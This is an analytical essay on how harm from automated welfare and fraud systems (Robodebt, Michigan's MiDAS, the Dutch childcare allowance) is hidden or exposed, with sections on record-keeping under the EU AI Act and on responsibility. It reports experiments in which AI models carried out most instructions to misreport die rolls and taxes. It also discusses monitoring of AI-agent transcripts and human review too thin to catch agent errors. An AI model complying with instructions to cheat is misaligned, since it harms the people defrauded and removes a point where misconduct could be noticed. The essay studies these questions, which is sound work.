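Part of software's advantage over human decisions is also smaller than it looks. Amsterdam detected its caseworkers' bias by counting the people they had wrongly flagged, without needing to know their motives. Anyone with good records of outcomes can check people for bias this way as well as software. But the city couldn't work out why its caseworkers flagged more women, or test a correction on last year's cases before trying it on real applicants. Obermeyer and colleagues did both for the risk score. The strongest part of the view is therefore that, given access,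 software makes the cause of a disparity much easier to find and possible repairs much easier to test.

Even then, a repair that works on old data may fail on new people, as Amsterdam's did. In an interview for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the computer scientist Hilde Weerts argues that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. An audit also needs evidence of the truth from outside the system it tests. The hospital had blood tests, but the DWP has only its own staff's decisions about who committed fraud. If those decisions are biased, a model that matches them will look accurate.

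The audits that outsiders have managed to carry out may also give too optimistic a picture. Reporters at Lighthouse Reports were used to agencies resisting their requests for months or years, so Amsterdam's immediate cooperation surprised them. Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the city had worked hard to make its model fair and was confident, at the time, that it had succeeded. An institution that suspects its model is unfair has much less reason to share its files. The same problem could arise with monitors that read every transcript of an AI agent, if the company that runs the agent also decides who sees what the monitors flag.

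## How Robodebt stayed in place, and the view that institutions keep harm hidden

Rotterdam could have tested its welfare fraud model for bias but never did. Some writers think choices like this, rather than anything about software, keep harm hidden. An organisation that gains from a practice has reasons not to examine it, and can use a computer system as a tool or an excuse. The sociologist Linsey McGoey calls it strategic ignorance when people avoid knowledge, or exploit its absence, to escape responsibility. For example, managers who never commission a study can't be accused of suppressing its findings.

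### Judging software by its setting

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that we can't tell much about an algorithm's harms from its statistics until we know who uses it and how. When Kentucky gave judges risk scores to help them set bail, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban ones. Even if a score were wrong equally often about both groups, people could still object to jailing anyone for a crime they might commit later.

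Narayanan's main example of software as a cover is hiring. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders test whether the products predict who will do a job well. One video tool gave the same recording much higher scores after testers added a bookshelf or glasses to it. Narayanan suspects, reasonably, that employers don't care whether the tools work, because they have no good way of choosing staff anyway. If that is right, they use the software because it cuts costs, helps them defend themselves in court and saves them from admitting the problem.

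The argument about appeals is stronger because it doesn't assume that institutions have a hidden motive. Explanations and appeals require staff, and institutions often automate to employ fewer people. Narayanan also concedes that companies and governments have generally been willing to fix plainly discriminatory algorithms once outsiders exposed them. Harm is harder to fix when the repair would defeat the system's purpose.

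### An average that created debts

Robodebt is a good test of this view because a public inquiry later obtained more than 958,000 government documents and questioned 115 witnesses. This account relies mainly on the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The scheme involved two Australian departments. The Department of Human Services paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law.

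Human Services compared the income people on benefits had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the person didn't explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefit, truthfully declaring no income. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The system divides this by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, say her benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights she was on benefit. A 10% penalty brings the debt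 to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

The law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight, so that help would arrive when they needed it. Averaging is accurate for someone with steady earnings, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work.

The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Previously, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply details. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes five years later. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, partly because letters went to old addresses. When people did not respond, the system averaged their income.

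Replying could be just as risky. Some people logged on and confirmed the employer's annual figure because it was correct, without being warned that the system would then average it. Officials had deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online, and the debt notices didn't explain the calculation. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

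Published totals differ because they measure different things. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. In May 2020 it had announced refunds for 470,000 debts, and one person could have several. The Australian Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives more than 500,000 victims, which presumably includes people the scheme pursued without collecting anything.

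The inquiry also puts the total debts written off at A$1.751 billion. This probably includes the refunded money, since the entire settlement a court approved in 2021 came to A$1.872 billion, including refunds, cancelled debts and other costs. If so, the government demanded about A$1 billion that it never collected.

### Five years of warnings

The earliest warnings came before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, and the department's policy staff warned that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015 Human Services told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes. But by 3 March the draft cabinet proposal didn't mention averaging and stated that no legislation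 was necessary. A cabinet committee approved it later that month, as part of a package the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

In September 2016 the online system expanded from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By December the press had run many stories about false debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, had written to the minister to explain the averaging error. Peter Whiteford, a professor who studied the scheme's data for the inquiry, also warned about averaging in 2017. Whiteford recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that". Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, tried to raise concerns inside the department in 2017.

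The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the federal government, began investigating the scheme in January 2017. Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion that allowed averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or court case to support it. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and said Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the figures, although the plan had always included that opportunity. The Ombudsman's report in April criticised many technical problems but accepted that the system's rules followed the law. Ministers then used the report to answer critics, including a Senate committee.

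Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, first questioned averaging in 2016, according to Bill Shorten in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports that tribunal member Terry Carney repeatedly ruled that debts calculated by averaging could not be legally enforced. According to Carney, the department usually appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy, but it never appealed any of these.

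The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that the tribunal didn't publish decisions at this first level, but an appeal would have made the cases public. By accepting each defeat instead of appealing, Human Services corrected one person's debt and could keep averaging everyone else's income. The official in charge of its internal reviews later admitted to never reading a significant 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

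In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department did not have the draft finalised or act on it. In March 2019 government lawyers gave Human Services similar advice about Masterton, a case before the Federal Court. Rather than defend averaging and obtain a ruling, Human Services used other evidence to recalculate the debt to zero, hoping to end the case. It also took steps to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who in September advised against averaging. In November, almost three years after the outcry of December 2016, the government settled a second case, Amato, and the court declared that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

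Outsiders saw the pattern within about three months of Robodebt's full launch, so detection lag describes the scheme poorly. Officials hid the legal advice, which let ministers present the visible harm as lawful debts and complaints from people who didn't want to pay.

### Concealment or incompetence

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. The preface to its report describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. An official inspector then found that the head of the anti-corruption commission had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a different team took up the cases in April 2025.

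The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services in 2015 by telling its officers that the scheme would not involve averaging. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, relied on such assurances and later discovered that Human Services had broken them. On the report's account, she then hid the problem by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017.

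The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services. Morrison's portfolio had put 51 proposals into that year's budget process, and ministers on the cabinet committee worked mostly from short summaries. The commission thought Morrison had probably simply trusted the departments' assurance that no legislation was needed. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the result. The commission also attributed Withnell's conduct partly to a rushed timetable, pressure from a senior manager and "profound ignorance" of social security law among compliance staff. It quoted the judge who approved the 2021 settlement, who would usually favour a stuff-up over a conspiracy as an explanation.

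This disagreement shows a weakness in the idea of strategic ignorance. An official who doesn't ask a question may fear the answer or may just be busy, and the files look the same in both cases. If every failure to ask counts as strategic, no evidence could refute the theory. The evidence for it is stronger where people already had the information and stopped it from going further, as they did with the 2014 advice.

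Even that can be hard to prove. Human Services paid the consultancy PwC to review the scheme but never took delivery of its critical final report. The Royal Commission's sealed chapter blamed Campbell for this. The anti-corruption investigators asked PwC for any record of an instruction not to finish the report and received eight documents, none of which recorded such an instruction. They concluded that Campbell had not acted corruptly.

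### Compensation, sanctions and another unlawful system

The findings of official misconduct led the victims' lawyers to seek more than the 2021 settlement had provided. A court approved a new settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that this brought the scheme's total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. By September 2019, the department had spent A$606 million to recover A$785 million, so the scheme had fallen far short of its promised savings even before the refunds. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes planned legislation to exempt about 125,000 people's compensation from tax and income tests.

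Officials faced much lighter consequences. A public service investigation ended in 2024 with fines and demotions but no dismissals. The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because criminal courts cannot use key admissions made in its hearings and the remaining evidence was too weak. *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026) reports a staff member's allegation that Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, mistreated her for taking part in the Royal Commission.

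The government told the anti-corruption commission in February 2026 that it had implemented the Royal Commission's recommendations on legal advice in budget proposals and on departments' dealings with the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission had also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions, and to publish tribunal rulings with wider legal significance.

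Unlawful automation continued after Robodebt. In August 2025 the Ombudsman reported that the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises job seekers who miss appointments or other obligations, had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 to give officials discretion over such cancellations, but the software kept cancelling payments automatically. This looks more like Colorado's wrong rules than like Robodebt, since a failure to update software can explain it without anyone wanting to hide anything.

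### What the automation added

Human Services had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often when the person agreed that it reflected their real income. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. Robodebt's original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years to review at the old pace. Software made the plan look affordable, and its savings depended on keeping staff out. A safeguard that put an officer back into each case would have removed the reason for the scheme, as one would expect from Narayanan's argument about appeals.

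The unlawful rule didn't need a computer, though. In 2015 staff ran a manual version that also raised debts from tax office data when people failed to reply. Later, when the online system worked badly, the department brought in large numbers of temporary workers, but this did not help because the rule stayed the same and averaging continued.

Automation did make the scheme more rigid. Markers on vulnerable people's files that should have kept them out of the scheme often lapsed, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Automation also gave staff an excuse. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2022) reproduces an account of a woman with a brain injury who kept getting calls about a debt while her appeal was pending, although her file recorded that collection should pause. Centrelink first suggested that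 the calls were a scam, then told her representative that "the computer is initiating these calls and they can't be overridden".

However, the scale of the automated version helped to expose the harm. Sending 20,000 letters a week caused an outcry within months, with no comparable reaction to the pilots or the manual version. Because so many people had received the same kind of false debt, journalists and charities could recognise a common cause. Robodebt therefore gives some support to the view that automation makes harm easier to find, even though the institution tried hard to avoid acting on what others had found.

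### Where the three views disagree

The views differ most clearly on records. If investigators can rerun a system, as Kleinberg and colleagues propose, good records should help them find its faults. Colorado's system kept too few records for that. The Australian government had kept many, but only an inquiry with legal powers could extract them. The unemployment fraud scandal in Michigan and the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands raise the same questions about whether a record of each case survives and who gets to see it.

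They also disagree about what answerability would achieve. Nissenbaum's barriers suggest that harm persists because responsibility is shared among so many people that no one feels it. In Australia, however, ministers and department heads were formally responsible throughout. If officials fear punishment, naming one of them as responsible may lead that person to look for errors or to hide them.

Another dispute concerns what would have happened under a different decision. Robodebt was an easy case because a payslip could show what someone had earned. A lender has no such document for the borrowers it rejects, so it may be unable to learn whether they would have repaid, even if it wants to.

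The views also differ on what complaints can achieve. If harm stays hidden because each person sees only their own case, pooling complaints should reveal it. Newspapers, charities and members of parliament did this for Robodebt's victims, but the scheme still ran for almost three more years. Complaints may accomplish little unless they reach someone who can overrule the institution.

It is also unclear how far this applies to AI agents. Robodebt applied a single rule that a tribunal member could refute with simple arithmetic. An agent's behaviour may follow no written rule, although its transcripts may show far more of its reasoning than a Centrelink debt notice showed of Robodebt's. Detecting subtle misbehaviour in those transcripts is partly a technical problem, but Robodebt also raises the question of whether the company running the agent would want to find it and would tell anyone.

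## Whether the record of each case survives

Robodebt's files survived, but other automated systems keep fewer records. An official who refuses a claim on a hunch may not write down a reason, and software designed with nowhere to record one will leave it out of every case. A database can also overwrite the data used in earlier decisions. Suppose a claimant reports earnings of $300 in March and $500 in May, and the system keeps only the latest figure. Anyone who checks the March payment in June will compare it with $500 and may conclude that a correct payment was too high.

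Information also disappears when one part of a process passes only its result to the next. A clerk picks a code from a menu, the software turns the code into a sentence in a letter, and nobody can tell afterwards why the clerk chose that code. A model gives a caseworker a risk score of 0.91 without the facts that raised it, so the caseworker can record only that the score was high.

A program can log every value it used, the time of each step and the user account that performed it, while a clerk who tried to write all that down would have little time left to process claims. Michigan's unemployment fraud system logged its steps in some detail but recorded no reasons for its most serious accusation.

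### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency opened the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to claimants in October 2013. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. The software looked for discrepancies between the wages employers had paid and what claimants had declared. If it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire and allowed ten days to reply online or fourteen by post. If no answer came in time, the agency's rules treated the claimant as having knowingly lied.

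Replying didn't necessarily help, because some multiple-choice answers triggered a fraud finding even when the person also indicated that any false information was unintentional. According to *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, an earlier ruling in the same lawsuit, the claimants alleged that the questionnaire did not give the reasons they were suspected. A consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, had advised the agency to put more detail on the form and to have an examiner review each decision the software recommended. The agency's new form left out the detail and dropped the old form's warning that not replying would lead to a fraud finding.

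Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had no way of assessing intent, yet the penalty could be four times the overpayment. The system's notices gave a reason for the overpayment, such as that the claimant had quit a job, but no reason for believing that the claimant had meant to deceive anyone. There was no record of reasoning about intent because neither the software nor a person had done any.

Khadija Cole claimed benefits in the spring of 2014. The agency later decided that she had earned $733.45 in each of 13 weeks, and charged her $4,706 for overpaid benefits plus an $18,824 penalty. The court saw evidence that the identical figures came from "income spreading", the same kind of averaging that Robodebt used.

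### Notices that nobody read

Many claimants did not reply because they did not know the agency had sent them a questionnaire. The agency posted questionnaires to the online accounts of people who had stopped claiming, and sent them a generic email telling them to log in. Patti Jo Cahoo received her last benefits in June 2013. The agency opened a fraud case against her in May 2014 and decided it a year later. She admitted that she sometimes deleted the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits.

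The agency sent its letters to Kristen Mendyk at a house she had left. The post office returned several of them between December 2014 and October 2016, so the agency had evidence that she wasn't getting them. It still took $5,983.71 from her wages and tax refunds. Mendyk maintained that she had reported the wrong amount by mistake, but during her bankruptcy she signed a court settlement admitting fraud, so anyone who reads her file without knowing this history will find a confession.

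A federal appeals court was less sympathetic in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), when it gave two of the agency's supervisors immunity. The judges noted that the agency had sent questionnaires and notices to all four remaining claimants, that it collected nothing until months or years later, and that the claimants could have appealed in the meantime. They found that no earlier case had clearly forbidden the forms, but did not decide whether the forms were constitutional. The claimants had also agreed to keep their addresses current or to check their accounts. But the agency's files could prove only that it had sent a notice, and it did little to find out whether anyone had received one.

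### What the log showed

MiDAS recorded each stage of a case, from "created" to "issue closed", with the name of the person who had moved it along, or the word "batch" if the software had. In a court case, an agency witness who had reviewed Mendyk's file testified that an examiner made the fraud findings against her. But the log had "batch" beside the deciding steps, which took several seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. A paper file would probably not have settled whether an examiner made the findings.

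The log could show who had decided, but employees' decisions weren't necessarily better than the software's. Employees' names appear beside nearly every step in the case of Michelle Davison, who won a late appeal in 2017. Staff worked from the same "logic trees" as the software, and these required a fraud finding if the claimant hadn't answered.

People often cite a 93% error rate for MiDAS. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the figure came from a state review of some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged, while the Associated Press (2017) applied it to more than 20,000 cases that the computer had handled alone. FOX 17 (2015), a local television station, reported a similar result from an earlier check, in which staff upheld only 582 of the 7,328 cases they re-examined.

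The complete review found a lower reversal rate than the 93% in the first large batch. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The state reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled, for a total of roughly 44,000 reversals, or 70%. The better figure for fully automated findings is therefore 85%.

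People whose fraud findings were reversed could still owe money. In most of the reversals, the state said, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 of the findings involving staff, and in 72% of those it had originally averaged wages over a whole quarter, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It now dropped such a case unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, which employers often failed to do. The agency had accused these people without that breakdown, the one record that could have shown whether they were working in the weeks they claimed benefits. Because the record was missing, the reversals don't prove that all of them were innocent.

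Even the number of victims is uncertain. Michigan Public (2023) gives the agency's figure of about 40,000 people wrongly accused. But in May 2017 the agency had used the same number for everyone whose case was under review, including people whose findings it later confirmed. The final review covered 49,910 people, some with several cases.

### Warnings, lawsuits and a settlement

Outsiders uncovered the false accusations, but the district court's 2021 opinion, also titled *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, shows that some insiders had doubts too. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice was not followed. The director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, switched off automated fraud findings around August 2015 because staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. When a federal official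 wrote the next month that software was not allowed to make such findings, she replied that the rules did not prohibit it. The US Department of Labor formally disagreed in November. A state audit the following April, reported by FOX 17 (2016), found that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them.

Recognising the fault took less than two years, but correcting it took much longer. The agency settled a first federal lawsuit in February 2017, agreeing among other things to suspend collection and review the automated findings (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*). Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

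A second group of claimants sought damages. The Michigan Supreme Court let their case proceed in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), by four votes to three according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The state settled for $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). More than 3,000 people shared the money, according to the claimants' lawyers in Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, an average of less than $6,700 each. The settlement covered only people who had lost money without a chance to be heard, so most of those the system had accused got nothing from it.

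### The Dutch childcare files

Michigan's missing reasoning had never existed. In the Netherlands, much of what parents needed did exist, and officials kept it from them.

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and settles the amount once it has the year's final figures. Until October 2019, the authority and the country's highest administrative court read the law as all or nothing. A parent who hadn't paid a small part of their own contribution, or couldn't prove they had, might have to repay the whole year's allowance. Debts often ran to tens of thousands of euros.

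From 2013 a model that learned from past applications gave new ones a risk score and sent the riskiest to an official. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official got no information about why a score was high. Without that information, an official can only ask for a lot of paperwork and look for something wrong with it. If a receipt was missing, the file would record the missing receipt as the reason for the debt, but not why the authority had picked that family.

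O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, writes that the system penalised dual nationality and low income. The Dutch data protection authority's findings on nationality were slightly different: the model used whether an applicant was Dutch as one indicator, and the tax authority had separately kept records of about 1.4 million people's dual nationality after it no longer needed them. The regulator ruled both practices unlawful and imposed a €2.75 million fine in 2021.

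The model explains only part of the scandal. Without needing an algorithm, officials also investigated childminding agencies they suspected of fraud, and stopped the allowance for parents who used them before establishing whether those parents had done anything wrong. A 2017 report by the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families with ties to one agency in Eindhoven.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of these parents, found that papers were missing from the files the authority gave the parents and the courts. Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, members of parliament from different parties, kept questioning ministers, and reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published what they learned from internal documents. In December 2019, parents who had asked for their files received page after page of blacked-out text. Menno Snel, the junior minister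 responsible, resigned that month.

The authority's own lawyer, Sandra Palmen, had advised in March 2017 that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven cases and should compensate the parents. Her memo took more than three years to reach parliament. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. By 2025 officials had recognised about 40,000 parents as victims.

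O'Sullivan argues that people flagged by such systems rarely see their score or the reasons for it, so the burden of proof falls on whoever has the least information. That is a fair description of the Dutch parents' situation. But a better explanation of the score would have gone to the same officials who blacked out the files. It would have helped caseworkers immediately, while the parents would still have had to fight to see it.

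### A journey home and a wrong code

In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested that they had left the country. That autumn The Guardian and The Detail, a Belfast news site, showed that many had been on holiday. Some families from Northern Ireland had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin. The land border has no routine passport checks, so the government had a record of their departure but not of their return. Others had booked a flight but never boarded it.

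HMRC treated the lack of a recorded return journey as evidence that the family had emigrated, just as Michigan's agency had treated a missing reply as evidence of fraud. HMRC's own payroll tax records would have shown that many of these parents were still working in Britain. It had checked those records during a trial but dropped the step when it expanded the scheme. It apologised, restored payments and reinstated the check. Families noticed this error within weeks because their payments stopped and they knew they had not emigrated.

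In New Zealand, the recorded reason for refusing food grants was false. 1News' *MSD told thousands food was 'not an essential need'* (2026) used official documents to show that the Ministry of Social Development had refused emergency food grants on that ground more than 8,000 times in six years. The ministry replied that staff had selected the wrong code in only 0.094% of more than 8.5 million applications, and that this didn't mean the decisions themselves were wrong.

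That percentage understates the problem, because most applications are approved and need no refusal code. The ministry says it approves 94–96% of food grant applications each year. If that rate holds for the 8.5 million, staff refused between 340,000 and 510,000, and the impossible reason appeared on about one refusal in fifty.

The ministry had known about the code for years. Newshub's *Ministry of Social Development clarifies food is 'essential'* (2021) describes a woman who asked for $20. An operator told her on the phone that she had spent earlier grants on vet bills, but the automatically generated letter she then received said that food was not essential. The ministry blamed a wrong choice from a drop-down menu and said that food should never have that label. In January 2026 a student received the same sentence after staff had told her that she had used up her monthly allowance, according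 to The Spinoff's *Ministry apologises after beneficiary told food 'not an essential need'* (2026). This time the ministry said it was reminding staff to choose the right reason. Removing the option from food applications would have been more reliable, though the ministry uses the code for other payments.

Both women knew the real reason only because somebody had told them. The other refusals may have had good reasons too, but the code doesn't record them, so an auditor could find them only if the clerk had also written a note. But 1News could count the error because it was a code. Finding the pattern would have been much harder if clerks had typed 8,000 slightly different explanations.

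In reply to a question about its office in Newtown, Wellington, the Ministry of Social Development (2026) explained that staff can record a client's request for a food grant only if the client has contact with them. A request from someone who gives up before reaching staff may therefore never appear in the statistics, even as a refusal. An earlier reply from the Ministry of Social Development (2026) gave no figures for December 2025 and January 2026 because of "system issues".

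### What the AI Act would preserve

The European Union's AI Act will make some record-keeping compulsory. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for benefits, or to reduce or reclaim benefits. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to keep the logs under its control for the same minimum period. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can alter the period.

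These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards companies would need weren't ready. The 2026 amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems like these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

A duty to store logs is mainly a remedy for deletion, which had little to do with the harm in any of these cases. Michigan never worked out whether people had lied, and Britain never recorded some journeys home. Dutch officials withheld papers they had. New Zealand kept a reason that was false. Logs would have helped most with the Dutch model, by preserving each family's score and the inputs behind it, if the designers had chosen to log those. But Article 12 requires a record of events, which need not include an explanation. (Article 86 separately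 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems.)

An agency can do a great deal of damage with software too simple to fall under the Act. MiDAS would probably not have been covered, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people. The federal court described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". HMRC's comparison of travel records looks much the same.

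Six months is also very short for cases like these. MiDAS decided its second case against Khadija Cole in February 2015, and she testified that she first heard of any fraud finding around the summer of 2016. An agency that kept its logs for only the legal minimum could have deleted them almost a year before she knew there was anything to contest. It would make more sense to start the retention period when the person learns of the decision, or at least to keep the log for as long as the institution can collect the debt.

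Companies object to the cost of keeping more records. Storage is cheap for a system that applies a few rules to each claim, but expensive for one that retrains often if each old version has to remain usable. Checking the records is expensive for both. Michigan didn't finish reviewing its fraud findings until two years after it switched off the automation, and a log that nobody read would not have shortened Cole's wait.

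Privacy is a more serious objection. A full record of a benefit claim may contain a family's income, illnesses and living arrangements, and European data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The Dutch tax authority broke that law by keeping nationality data it should have deleted, so an instruction to keep everything could have made its conduct worse. Limits on who may open a record, and for what purpose, would address much of this concern. The limits would still have to let claimants see their own records, since protecting their privacy is a poor reason to deny them access.

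## Whether anyone can be made to answer for a decision

A claimant who obtains her complete file may still find nobody willing to defend the decision in it. People who write about automation often make the psychological claim that people feel less responsible for an act when a machine carries it out for them. They also often claim that nobody can be held responsible afterwards once a machine is involved. The two claims sound alike, but either could be true without the other. For example, a manager may feel no guilt and still lose a lawsuit, and a reviewer may feel terrible about a decision that no court would blame on her.

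### Cheating through a machine

Some of the best evidence on the psychology comes from Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They showed 597 Americans ten die rolls on a screen and paid them one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report would earn 35 cents and a report of ten sixes would earn 60.

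Some participants reported their die rolls themselves. The others had a simple program report for them, and the researchers varied how people instructed it. One group wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 2". Another group trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports: one where every report was accurate, one where some were inflated, and one where every report was six. A third group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

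About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest. The share fell to 75% among those who wrote rules, 50% among those who chose examples and 15% among those who used the dial. In a second experiment with 801 people, participants in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first experiment.

Köbis and colleagues favour the explanation that the dial let people ask for more money without telling the program to lie, whereas a dishonest rule-writer had to specify that a 2 should become a 6. If they are right, the instructions that make cheating easiest also leave the weakest evidence of intent. An investigator who finds a written rule that treats every unanswered letter as fraud knows what its author wanted, but a setting that tells a system to recover as much money as possible is much easier to explain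 away.

However, someone setting the dial at random would have chosen the honest position one time in seven, or about 14%, which is close to the 15% the researchers found. Some of the drop may therefore come from how they laid out the choices. The pattern held when they relabelled the ends of the dial and when they analysed the size of the reported numbers, but neither check rules out that explanation.

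The experiments also measured what people did, not how responsible they felt. The researchers did ask participants about their moral emotions but could not clearly interpret the answers. The stakes were a few cents, and the participants worked alone, without the managers and colleagues who influence decisions in a welfare office.

Later experiments used ordinary written instructions. In the die game, 390 people asked for some cheating about a quarter of the time, and there was no evidence that they asked AI models to cheat more often than they asked human assistants. In another game, a 35% tax on participants' earnings went to the Red Cross. People intended to declare 82.9% of their earnings when they instructed a machine and 85.0% when they instructed a person.

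People and AI models differed much more in how often they obeyed than in the instructions they received. Across the two games, people carried out roughly 25–40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although obeying would have earned them more. AI models carried out about 60% of them in the tax game and 95% in the die game. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, so the percentages may not apply to current models. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced the cheating most.

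A program that follows instructions without objecting could make harm harder to notice. A person who objects to an instruction may tell somebody about it, as the compliance officer Colleen Taylor tried to do during Robodebt. If a program does the work instead, there may be nobody to report the problem.

### Thirty-six seconds per decision

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that there may be nobody who can properly answer for a decision. They consider companies where AI agents write software and a person must approve each change. To be responsible for a decision, they say, someone needs both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it, which means enough time, attention and information to work out why it was made and how it could go wrong. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision takes effect and nobody has both.

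One analysis compares the number of decisions that arrive in a given time, G, with the number a reviewer can understand in that time, H. While G is no greater than H, the reviewer can examine each decision. A company can increase G quickly by running more agents at once, but it can raise H only about as fast as it can hire people. Once G exceeds some multiple of H, the reviewer has too little time to understand the decisions and approves them based on quick signals, such as a message that the automated tests have passed.

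Suppose an organisation has 50 reviewers who each work seven hours a day, and its agents produce 35,000 decisions a day. The reviewers have 350 hours a day in total, which gives them 36 seconds per decision. If it takes ten minutes to understand a decision, they can properly review 2,100 a day, or 6% of the total. The organisation would need about 833 reviewers to properly review every decision.

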